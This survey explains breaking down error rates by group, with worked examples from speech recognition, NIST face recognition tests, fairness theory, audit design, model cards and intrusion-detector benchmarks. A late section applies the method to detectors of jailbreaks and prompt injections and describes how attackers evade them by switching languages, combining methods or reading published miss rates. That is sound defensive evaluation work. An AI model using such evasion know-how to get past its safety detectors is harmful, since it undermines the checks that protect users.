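Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested transcription systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 19.8 hours of audio from interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers in the US, matched by age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts divided by the number of words spoken. The average rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and every system had a substantial gap.

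To test whether differences in grammar or vocabulary explained the gap, Koenecke and colleagues compared short, identically worded phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large. They attribute it to the acoustic models, the components that link sounds to words, and recommend training on more African American Vernacular English. This comparison gets closer to a cause than Gender Shades did, although it doesn't separate the effects of accent from those of recording conditions.

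### NIST's tests of face recognition

Gender Shades tested systems that guess gender from one photograph, though people often cite it as evidence that face recognition fails Black women. Face recognition is a different task, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) looked for similar gaps between demographic groups in face recognition. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests algorithms that developers submit. Some are prototypes, so the results do not all describe products in use.

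The study ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots, portraits from immigration and visa applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a rough proxy and limited their analysis of those photographs to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

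A face recognition system can make a false match, pairing photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, failing to pair two photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as most real systems do, and reported both error rates for each group. Most academic studies, they write, instead compare false non-matches at a fixed false match rate. That hides any differences in false matches, which is where the largest gaps turned out to be:

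- False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On application portraits they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe.
- Women had false match rates two to five times as high as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.
- False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern varied more from one algorithm to another.

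Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database for a face were also exceptions, with no detectable differences in false matches between demographic groups. In a search of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were higher for African American women, but not with every algorithm (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

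One group's false match rate can be 100 times another's even when both rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. Whether that is reassuring depends on the use. A rate of 1% might be tolerable when a system compares one traveller with one passport, but a system with that rate would be useless for searching even a few hundred faces.

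Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, gives the arithmetic. If a search of N faces amounts to N independent comparisons, each with a false match rate of m, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, or roughly N × m when that product is small.

A casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million, would wrongly flag about five visitors a day, or one in 2,000. If the false match rate were 100 times as high, it would wrongly flag nearly 500 a day. These estimates assume that the algorithm compares each visitor with each cheat separately, which some search algorithms do not do.

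### Where things stood in 2026

Grother reports that false match rates still vary by demographic group for most of the algorithms submitted to NIST, even though accuracy has improved greatly. For example, an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times as high. These comparisons pair people of the same sex, age band and country, who are the most likely to resemble each other.

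He also reports results from searching visa portraits with photographs from border crossings. With its threshold set to give a false match in about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women, one algorithm gave a false match in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Algorithms submitted since then may perform differently.

NIST also publishes a running comparison of one-to-one matching algorithms, *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. It divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, it lists the best and worst false match rates and several measures of the spread between them. For the related task of estimating a person's age from a photograph, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that demographic gaps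 were narrowing among the newest algorithms.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the US had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to mistaken face recognition by March 2026. Regulators also barred the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in its stores. They noted that the system had produced higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

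### Why an audit's gap may not be the gap in use

The gap in a system's error rates between demographic groups may differ considerably from one set of cases to another. In NIST's 2019 tests of face recognition, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates on mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest on lower-quality border photographs. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality, because police take mugshots with equipment standardised to suit all races.

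The number of errors a deployed system makes also depends on whom the operator searches for and whose faces are in the database. Grother illustrates this with a database of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger, a ratio of 100, and people never match across groups. Suppose the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database. Multiplying the searches by the group's size in the database and its false match rate gives approximately 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. The ratio falls to 25 because the larger group has four times as many faces to match against. If the operator searched for ten times as many people from the smaller group, the ratio of wrongly matched people would be 250.

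In police investigations, the system often returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, whether or not any is a good match. Every search for someone who is not in the database therefore returns false candidates, whatever the person's group. The outcome depends on how well a human reviewer rejects them, which NIST's tests of algorithms do not measure. An error rate cannot be calculated from the nine arrests, because nobody has a full count of searches or of mistakes.

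The causes of these gaps are even harder to establish from outside. Grother and colleagues did not try to explain their results. Some Chinese algorithms performed well on East Asian faces, which is consistent with the theory that gaps come from unrepresentative training data, but the auditors could not retrain an algorithm to test it. Buolamwini and Gebru likewise caution that skin tone itself may not cause the errors they found. It may correlate with facial shapes or forms of gender presentation that were rare in the training photographs.

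### When the best possible model still has a gap

Pfohl and colleagues trace the gaps that remain even with the best possible model to the ways in which groups can differ. Their analysis concerns models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, from some inputs. In the first two rows of this table the inputs help cause the outcome, as smoking causes disease, and in the last two the outcome causes the inputs, as disease causes symptoms:

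| Name | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The risk for people with the same inputs |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same inputs | How common each input is |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease presents |
| Presentation shift | How the disease presents | How common the disease is |

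The best possible predictor gives each person their true probability of disease given the inputs, and in none of these settings does using it guarantee equal performance across groups. The blood test on which more of one group get a middling reading is a case of covariate shift, provided that a given reading carries the same risk in both groups. Here the test has three possible readings, and each group has 100 people:

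| Reading | Share with the disease | Group 1 | Group 2 | Best model's accuracy | Worse model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 45 people | 20 people | 90% | 90% |
| Middle | 30% | 10 people | 60 people | 70% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 45 people | 20 people | 90% | 90% |

The best model predicts disease only for high readings. It is right for 88% of group 1 and 78% of group 2, and no other way of using this blood test would be more accurate for group 2.

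Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to detect such cases. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match group 2's mix of readings, then compares the model's accuracy on this reweighted population with its accuracy on group 2. Here both are 78%, so the difference in readings accounts for the entire gap. Under label shift, the evaluator can control for disease status in the same way, provided the model does not use group membership as an input. In the other settings, neither control is generally enough.

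A controlled comparison can also hide a gap that a better model would narrow. The worse model in the table wrongly predicts disease for middle readings. It is right for 84% of group 1 and only 54% of group 2, a 30-point gap, of which 20 points were avoidable. But its accuracy for any given reading is the same in both groups, so the whole gap disappears after controlling for the reading. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend using the controlled comparison in addition to the ordinary breakdown.

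They tried the method on two prediction tasks using US census data, with results broken down by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between groups when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but less of it when the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs left out something relevant.

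### How selection bias can hide a gap

A breakdown by group can hide a model's failures when the test data are a skewed sample. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people with a certain reading have a disease, in both groups, but half of the sick people in group 2 are missing from the data because they never see a doctor. For every 100 such people in group 2, the data then contain 10 who are sick and 80 who are healthy, so the apparent risk is 11% instead of 20%.

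A model that learned a separate risk for each group would give these people a risk of 11%. That figure would match the recorded data exactly, but it is little more than half the true risk. Breaking down or reweighting the recorded data alone could not reveal the problem, because the missing patients are not in those data.

The damage depends on how people are selected into the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on people's inputs or only on their group, the best model for each group remains accurate in the full population. If selection depends on the outcome as well as on inputs or group, as in the example, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

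### Unequal base rates

Even with representative data, some measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed this in 2017 for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. The result follows from the definitions of the error rates. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share who reoffend, let D be the detection rate, and let V be the precision, the share of the tool's flags that are correct. The false-positive rate is then

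F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D

If two groups have the same D and V but different base rates, they must have different false-positive rates, unless the tool never raises a false flag or never catches anyone. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with the tool catching 80% of reoffenders in each and 80% of its flags being correct:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
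| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone in group 1 who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group 2 who would not reoffend. The tool could equalize the false-positive rates by flagging 160 of the 800 people in group 2 who do not reoffend, but then only half of its flags in group 2 would be correct, compared with 80% in group 1. An auditor who looks at enough measures will therefore always find a gap in such a tool, and has to decide which errors matter most.

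### Why a gap is still a reason to investigate

These objections apply much less to the audits described here than to predictions of disease or crime. A legislator's recorded gender, the words in an interview and the identity of a person in a photograph are already settled, and a better system can usually get them right. The updates from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ removed most of the errors on darker-skinned women in at least one product, so those errors were avoidable. Some of the search algorithms NIST tested had no detectable differences in false matches between groups.

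Chouldechova's result does not make NIST's hundredfold differences between groups unavoidable. The false match rate is calculated only from pairs of images of different people, and the false non-match rate only from pairs of images of the same person. Both rates can therefore be equal across groups even if impostors are more common in some groups than in others, though precision would then differ.

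When a system predicts uncertain outcomes, a gap between groups has more possible explanations, but most of them call for some action. In the blood-test example, comparing the two models would show that 20 of the 30 points came from a bad rule for middle readings. The other 10 points are unavoidable only if no other test is used. A second test that separated sick from healthy people with middle readings would mostly help group 2, but nobody would have a reason to look for one if the first evaluation had reported only overall accuracy.

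Pfohl et al. (2023) warn in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* that controlling for an unsuitable variable can produce misleading results. For instance, controlling for image quality in an audit of face recognition at a border might make a performance gap between people with lighter and darker skin vanish. But if the images were poor because the cameras exposed darker skin badly, people with darker skin would still have the same trouble getting through.

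## Guidance on designing and documenting a breakdown, and what practitioners do with it

Many disagreements about what an audit proves come from decisions the auditors made before testing. Barocas and colleagues discuss eleven such decisions, using face analysis as their running example. They want evaluators to publish their choices and the reasons for them, because many of these choices affect the results.

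### Goal, evaluator and setting

An evaluator first has to decide what the evaluation is for. The purpose may be to show that a gap exists, as the American Civil Liberties Union did with Amazon's face recognition product, or to find out why it exists, as Koenecke and colleagues did when they compared identical phrases from Black and white speakers. The evaluator may study a gap that particular people have already experienced, as the news organisation ProPublica did when it examined the risk scores that real defendants had received from COMPAS. Or the evaluator may study a gap that future users might experience, as NIST does when it tests how algorithms might perform for anyone.

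The evaluator also has to choose between a confirmatory and an exploratory design. In a confirmatory evaluation, as in an experiment, the evaluator states a hypothesis beforehand and accounts for everything else that could affect performance. This is practical only with a few groups and a few other factors. An exploratory evaluation can be less strict, but it can only suggest what to investigate further.

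Outside evaluators tend to be more credible than developers and may notice problems that developers overlook. But they seldom see inside a system, and some systems have no public outputs. Developers know how the parts of their system fit together and can test it before release, when they can still prevent harm. Outsiders can test it that early only if the developer gives them access.

Testing a whole system measures the failures users will meet, while testing its components makes causes easier to find. Barocas and colleagues warn about systems that depend on other systems, such as face identification software, which can only work on faces that a face detector has already found. Suppose the detector finds 99% of lighter-skinned faces and 90% of darker-skinned ones, and the software then identifies 95% of the faces it receives from each group. An evaluator who used only photographs in which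 the detector had found a face would see no gap, even though the two systems together identify about 94% of lighter-skinned people and 85.5% of darker-skinned people.

The test setting matters for similar reasons. An evaluator could test a face recognition lock on stored photographs, or ask employees and strangers to try to get through the actual door. The second test includes the real lighting, the way people stand and any guard who can overrule the software. It also costs more, and outsiders often can't run it.

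### Which groups to compare

Evaluators of systems that process people's faces can group them by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because they are often tied to disadvantage, but it can be hard to tell which ones a person belongs to. Official records may conflict with how people describe themselves, and guessing from appearance can be wrong and offensive. Barocas and colleagues think it is especially important to ask people how they identify when records and self-descriptions might conflict.

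Observable properties avoid some of these problems but raise others. Somebody has to decide what counts as short hair, and a performance gap between people with short and long hair doesn't reveal much about performance by gender. Some people may also object to disaggregated evaluation regardless of its benefits, because a collection of faces with group labels can do harm if misused.

### Three ways to account for other factors

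Groups usually differ in more than the attribute that interests the evaluator. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this: testing a representative sample, holding the other factors constant, and varying them deliberately. Each supports different conclusions, as an invented example shows. Here a face recognition system fails to recognise some of its users, and glasses make failures more likely:

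| | Failure rate without glasses | Failure rate with glasses | Share who wear glasses | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| Men | 2% | 6% | 50% | 4% |

With a representative sample, the evaluator tests people who resemble the system's users, in the conditions where they use it. In the example, this gives a failure rate of 4% for both women and men. The evaluator can correctly conclude that the system fails equally often for women and men in this population, but not that it works equally well for both, since the women's failure rate would be 7% if half of them wore glasses.

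A representative sample can also show a gap that has little to do with the groups. NIST's 2019 tests found more false non-matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the two photographs in each pair may have differed between these groups, and faces change with age. Barocas and colleagues therefore consider this approach suitable for exploratory evaluations but not confirmatory ones. It is comparatively easy, so many well-known evaluations have used it.

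An evaluator might hold glasses constant by testing only people without them. The failure rate would then be 2% for both women and men, and the evaluator would miss that the system fails twice as often for women with glasses as for men with glasses. Glasses could not have caused a gap found this way, so the approach can give good evidence that a gap exists, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that there is none.

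Varying the factor means testing people with and without glasses in each group and reporting all four rates. Only this approach shows the difference between 12% and 6%. If the evaluator also recruits the same proportion of glasses wearers in each group, the overall rates become comparable. If half of each group wore glasses, the overall rates would be 7% for women and 4% for men. According to Barocas and colleagues, this approach gives the most conclusive evidence that a gap does or doesn't exist.

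It also requires the most data. Adding three levels of lighting and four age bands to the example would turn four cells into 48, and at 100 people per cell the evaluator would need 4,800 people. The evaluator also has to know in advance which factors matter. An evaluator who didn't think of glasses, for example, would not have recorded whether people wore them.

Giving every group the same mix may be impossible, since some hairstyles are much more common among women than men. In that case, Barocas and colleagues suggest a regression model, which estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the others. They recommend a generalized linear mixed-effects model, which can also handle several recordings from one speaker but makes strong assumptions about how the data vary. The reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues has a similar purpose. Neither method can separate the effects of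 two factors that always occur together. If everyone with glasses appears in a dim photograph and nobody else does, no analysis can show whether glasses or darkness caused the failures.

Evaluators should not adjust away some differences between groups. If a system fails on hairstyles that mostly women wear, Barocas and colleagues think it reasonable to call the result a gender gap, because the errors mostly affect women. Recording hairstyle would still help the developer find the cause. Evaluators can adjust for differences in the time between photographs, because these reflect how someone assembled the test set and not how the system treats people. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about cause and effect, which Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state openly.

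### Where the test cases come from

The choice of test cases largely determines which of the three approaches is possible. Barocas and colleagues compare four sources:

| Source | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups and no labels for other factors |
| Material from the web | The evaluator can pick sources that are rich in the groups of interest | The evaluator usually has to guess people's groups, and rarely has their consent |
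| Records of the system's own use | Match the real users and conditions | Small groups stay small, and the evaluator can't balance other factors |
| New data from participants | The evaluator can balance groups, record every factor, ask people how they identify, and pay them | Slow and very expensive |

Records of use are the only option for studying harm that particular people have already suffered. New data from participants are the best basis for a confirmatory evaluation, but recruiting can leave people out too. In one project that Barocas and colleagues cite, many people with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved systems for people like them. Recruiting heavily from disadvantaged groups also puts more of the work on them.

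Consent is a particular problem with photographs from the web, because the photographer usually chooses the licence and the person in the picture may not know about it. All four sources can also contain wrong answers labelled as correct. If nobody knows how many there are or which ones, the results are meaningless, however careful the rest of the design.

Sharing the data also involves a trade-off. ProPublica published its data and code, which let other researchers challenge its conclusions about COMPAS. Buolamwini and Gebru limited their dataset to non-commercial research to reduce the risk of misuse, so a company that wanted to test its own product the same way had to build a similar dataset.

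### Datasheets and model cards

Evaluators need somewhere to record all this. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. They list questions for dataset creators by stage of work: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think about them.

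The questions on composition matter most for a breakdown. Creators have to state whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how representative the sample is. They also have to describe missing information and known errors. If the data concern people, they have to state whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and if so, how it identifies them and how large each one is.

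Gebru and colleagues answer the questions for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people released in 2007 to test face recognition. Its creators had published no figures on subpopulations, so Gebru and colleagues take them from a 2014 study that paid three crowdworkers to label each image. By their labels, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were white, and only 1.57% were 20 or younger. These figures show that the dataset is unsuitable for testing a product for teenagers.

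The shares are less useful for intersectional groups. Women made up 22.5% of the people and Black people 8.47%, so the number of Black women could be anywhere from zero to about 487. An evaluator would need the actual count of Black women, but creators can omit it and still answer the question as worded.

Gebru and colleagues tried early versions of the datasheet questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. Some companies may be reluctant to publish a datasheet because it takes time to write and can expose them to legal risk.

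Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to document released models. Each card lists "relevant factors", which could foreseeably affect performance, separately from "evaluation factors", for which the developers report results. If the two lists differ, the developers have to explain why, so readers can see which breakdowns are missing.

The example card for a smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. It reports results only for age and gender, because no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the rest.

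The results come in two parts, "unitary" for one factor at a time and "intersectional" for combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for both with an example from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

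The smile detector is a smaller example of the same need. It missed more smiles among men than among women, but a much larger share of the smiles it detected were false for older men than for any other group. A developer who saw only the results for men and women would not have known that photographs of older men might help.

Another example card covers a detector of toxic comments from Perspective API, a Google-backed moderation tool. The testers swapped words for different groups of people into template sentences. This method holds the rest of the sentence constant, but templates cover only a narrow range of sentences. Version 1 did badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across groups. The card reports only a variant of AUROC, so a website owner could not tell how many harmless comments about gay people the detector would flag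 at a given threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing on two datasets, one that matches typical use and one with cases likely to be harder. They concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

### Reporting miss rates and both kinds of gap

Barocas and colleagues advise evaluators to report errors rather than successes. They quote a NIST report that describes a "high-nineties" effect, in which readers treat all figures close to 100% as roughly the same. For example, detection rates of 98% and 96% look almost identical, but a system with the lower rate misses 4% of attacks instead of 2%, so twice as many get through.

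They also discuss two ways to express a gap. If a system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the absolute gap is 9 percentage points and the relative gap is a factor of ten. The two can give opposite impressions, as these three pairs of attack families show:

| Detection rates | Miss rates | Absolute gap | Relative gap in misses | Extra misses per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
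| 99.99% and 99.9% | 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 times | 9 |
| 98% and 96% | 2% and 4% | 2 points | 2 times | 200 |
| 60% and 50% | 40% and 50% | 10 points | 1.25 times | 1,000 |

The relative gap is largest in the first row, where the practical difference is smallest. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes the same pattern in NIST's face recognition results. A critic could therefore quote the relative gap and a vendor the absolute gap, and both would be correct.

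A report that gives each group's error rate lets readers calculate both gaps for themselves. It should also give the number of cases in each group, because a group with two misses in 50 has twice the error rate of a group with one miss in 50, but that difference could easily be chance.

### Applying the method to attacks

Most of these choices carry over to detectors of attacks, with attack family in the place of gender or skin tone:

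| Choice | Face recognition at a door | Detector of jailbreaks or prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Does it fail more often for women, and why? | Does it miss one attack family more often, and why? |
| System or component | The face detector, the face matcher or both | The detector alone, or together with the language model behind it |
| Setting | Stored photographs or the actual door | Stored prompts or a working agent with its tools |
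| Factor of interest | Gender or skin tone | Attack family |
| Additional factors | Lighting, glasses, age | Language, length, harm topic, difficulty |
| Representative sample | The people who use the door | Attacks from real traffic |
| Holding factors constant | Only people without glasses | Only short English prompts on one harm topic |
| Varying factors | People with and without glasses in each group | Each family in several languages, lengths and harm topics |
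| Metrics | False matches and false non-matches by group | Miss rate by family, and false-positive rate on benign cases in the same languages, lengths and topics |
| Openness | Publish without exposing the people in the data | Publish without helping attackers |

Attacks are easier to study than people in one respect, because a tester can rewrite the same harmful request with every attack method in every language, so that only the method or the language changes. A tester can't photograph the same person as a man and as a woman. Rewriting 100 requests with five attack families in three languages gives 1,500 attacks, in 15 cells of 100. The tester also knows which family each attack belongs to without having to guess.

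Some combinations are impossible, such as a short attack that works by filling the prompt with hundreds of examples. Length is part of that method, much as certain hairstyles go with gender, so adjusting for it could hide a real weakness. Difficulty needs even more care, because if "difficult" means that detectors tend to miss an attack, comparing families only at equal difficulty removes the gap that the tester is looking for. Grading attacks by the skill or money needed to mount them avoids this problem.

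The analogy fails because attackers can switch to another attack family when a detector improves. A representative sample of last year's attacks therefore reflects what worked against last year's detector, and may poorly predict next year's attacks.

Records of real attacks are also incomplete. Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attacks from each of two families, catches 950 of one and 100 of the other, and the operator logs only what it flags. The log would contain 1,050 attacks, and the second family would make up less than 10% of them, despite being half of all attacks. The detector would also score 100% on its own log, because the attacks it missed are absent, like the patients who never see a doctor in the earlier example of selection bias.

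Holding factors constant has a similar weakness, since attackers can switch to whatever the tester left out. If a company tests only in English, attackers can try other languages. They can also combine methods, such as by translating a persuasive rewording, and a detector that catches each method separately may miss the combination.

New attack families also keep appearing, so even a test that varies every known factor can only show that there was no gap among the families known at the time. The test set therefore needs regular additions. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet each time a dataset is updated, which would let readers see which families a given result covers.

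Attackers can use a published table of miss rates by attack family to choose the family the system misses most often, a problem that audits of face recognition don't have. An evaluator could give the developer time to improve detection of that family before naming it in public. Keeping the breakdown secret indefinitely would leave buyers with only the pooled rate, while attackers could still find the weakness by trial and error.

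### How product teams made these choices

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, tried out the design process of Barocas and colleagues on working teams. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager from each team, then took seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops to plan a breakdown by demographic group. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and none of the teams continued planning between them, although the researchers had encouraged them to.

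Choosing a metric was easy for teams with a standard one, such as word error rate for speech recognition, but most had none. One text prediction team usually measured how often people accepted its suggestions. The team realised that a difference in acceptance between groups would not necessarily reveal harm, so it invented new measures of quality. Other teams that created new metrics could not agree on whether to use them.

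The fraud detection team's stakeholders disagreed about how strict the model should be. Government auditors wanted it as strict as possible, while the money-transfer companies that bought it did not want it to flag almost every client. The team let the companies define the best metric. Nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag, although they had the most to lose from false positives.

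Teams wanted advice from affected people and from experts when they chose groups, but most had no process for getting it. They often relied on their own backgrounds instead. Every team listed more groups than it could study, and the workshops produced little agreement on which should come first. Participants suggested several rules:

- Some wanted to start with the most severe harms, but they had to guess at severity. Several proposed multiplying it by the number of users affected, which favours large groups over small ones that may suffer more.
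- Some preferred groups for which they already had data, or whose problems looked easy to fix. One participant gave the example of British English speakers, who are unlikely to get especially bad service.
- Some considered how bad a failure would look in a newspaper headline or on social media, which favours people who can publicise their complaints.
- Some followed the company's sales strategy, which ranked languages and countries in tiers. A group in a low-tier market might wait years for both the product and the evaluation.

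Most of these rules make it less likely that a team will test the group for which its product works worst. An evaluation could follow every sampling recommendation and still miss the main problem because the team never chose to test that group.

The next obstacle was getting demographic data. Rules protecting users' privacy kept teams from learning their race, gender or age, and several teams had no approved way to collect this information. Some considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs, but one participant recognised that the data would then come from people who type and talk like those who build the systems.

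Pressure to release products quickly in new countries made all of this harder. Managers also wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. Outside audits may help, since they can provide the first evidence without the company's money.

The study has limits. Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products, and all the participants had volunteered. Teams less interested in fairness might do less, and companies might do more if the law required it. The workshops covered only planning, so they could not show whether any team later ran its evaluation.

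### Later studies of language-model products

Later interviews suggest that language models have made some of these problems worse. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners in the summer of 2024 about how they test for outputs that stereotype or demean social groups. Researchers have published many datasets and tools for this purpose, but no more than two of the 12 used any one of them.

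Some participants had found mislabelled cases, and one had rejected a dataset on gender bias because many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model might have seen the answers in training. All 12 had turned down tests that did not fit their product. For instance, a test built from casual conversation might not suit a workplace tool.

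Participants also faced organisational barriers. Some companies would not let staff send customer data to outside tools, and licences ruled out some datasets. One participant's company wanted something closer to ordinary software testing, with about 30 cases that must never fail, but it was unclear how to reduce a large benchmark to so few. A list that short is too small to report results for many groups, although it could include a few cases from each.

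Harvey and colleagues caution that their interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Their unsolicited emails to 73 people led to one interview, and the people who agreed to talk across the study were probably more likely than others to have had trouble with public tests.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models from other companies. Neither this study nor Harvey's was about breakdowns by group as such, but both show how teams treat test results. A data scientist who worked on content moderation had chosen the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it gave colleagues "one number". Presenting precision and recall separately, this participant thought, would not help people understand.

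A moderation team would need to know whether a system misses harmful posts or flags harmless ones, and F1 doesn't distinguish the two. A system that catches two-thirds of harmful posts and never flags a harmless one has an F1 score of 0.80, and so does a system that catches every harmful post but a third of whose flags are wrong.

The main finding of van der Maden and colleagues is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronising, which had not occurred to its developers. They accepted that this was a problem but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, answer length or something else. Another team could not say what it would do if its product scored 0.5 on a measure of whether answers were based on the right documents.

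A breakdown solves only part of this problem. It can identify the users or attacks for which a product fails, but not the component at fault. A language-model product may combine a prompt, a search system and several settings, and finding the cause would take separate tests of these components, as Barocas and colleagues suggest. One participant had made results easier to act on by linking every test to a written requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet.

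The same participant also said that when evaluators reported faults late in development, the team released the product anyway, and nobody later paid to fix them.

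## Standard laboratory tests of intrusion and spoof detectors

Product teams usually have to choose their own groups, but testers of intrusion and spoof detectors have used shared lists of attacks for years. A shared list lets buyers compare products attack by attack, though it goes out of date as attackers find new methods.

### The DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, ran the tests that DARPA sponsored. For the 1998 round it built a network that imitated the traffic of a government site with hundreds of users, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against it. Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled traffic to develop their detectors, then two weeks of unlabelled traffic as the test. Lippmann and colleagues sorted the attacks into four categories by what the attacker gains: probes; remote-to-local attacks, which give an outsider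 access to a machine; denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine so that nobody can use it; and user-to-root attacks, which give someone with an ordinary account full control of a machine.

The evaluators also separated old attack types, which appeared in the labelled traffic, from new ones, which appeared only in the test. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the old attacks but missed about half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. Developers could write rules for attacks they had seen, but those rules often failed on new ones.

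The 1999 round added computers running Windows NT and raised the number of attack types to 58. Every system completely missed the same ten types. The breakdown also showed that systems that watched network traffic did best on old probes and old denial-of-service attacks, while systems that read the logs of individual machines did best on user-to-root attacks against Solaris, a version of Unix. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that a combination of systems would have outperformed any single one.

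In 2000, the security researcher John McHugh published a long criticism of both rounds. The laboratory had never shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that set off false alarms, so the false alarm figures might not apply to a real network. McHugh also objected to the four categories because they describe what the attacker gains, while a detector receives only packets and log entries. Two attacks in one category may look nothing alike in that data, so a low detection rate for a category gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

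Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later found artefacts in the data that supported the first complaint. They reported that one field in the 1999 packets, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, took certain values only in hostile traffic, so a detector could have caught attacks by learning a quirk of the simulator.

### How the KDD dataset rewarded catching floods

The organisers of the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, turned the 1998 traffic into a dataset with one record per network connection. Contestants had to label each record as normal or as one of the four attack categories. The winning entry did this well overall and very badly on two of the categories:

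| Class | Test records | Share of test set | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 229,853 | 73.9% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 60,593 | 19.5% | 99.5% |
| Remote-to-local | 16,189 | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Probe | 4,166 | 1.3% | 83.3% |
| User-to-root | 228 | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| All | 311,029 | 100% | 92.7% |

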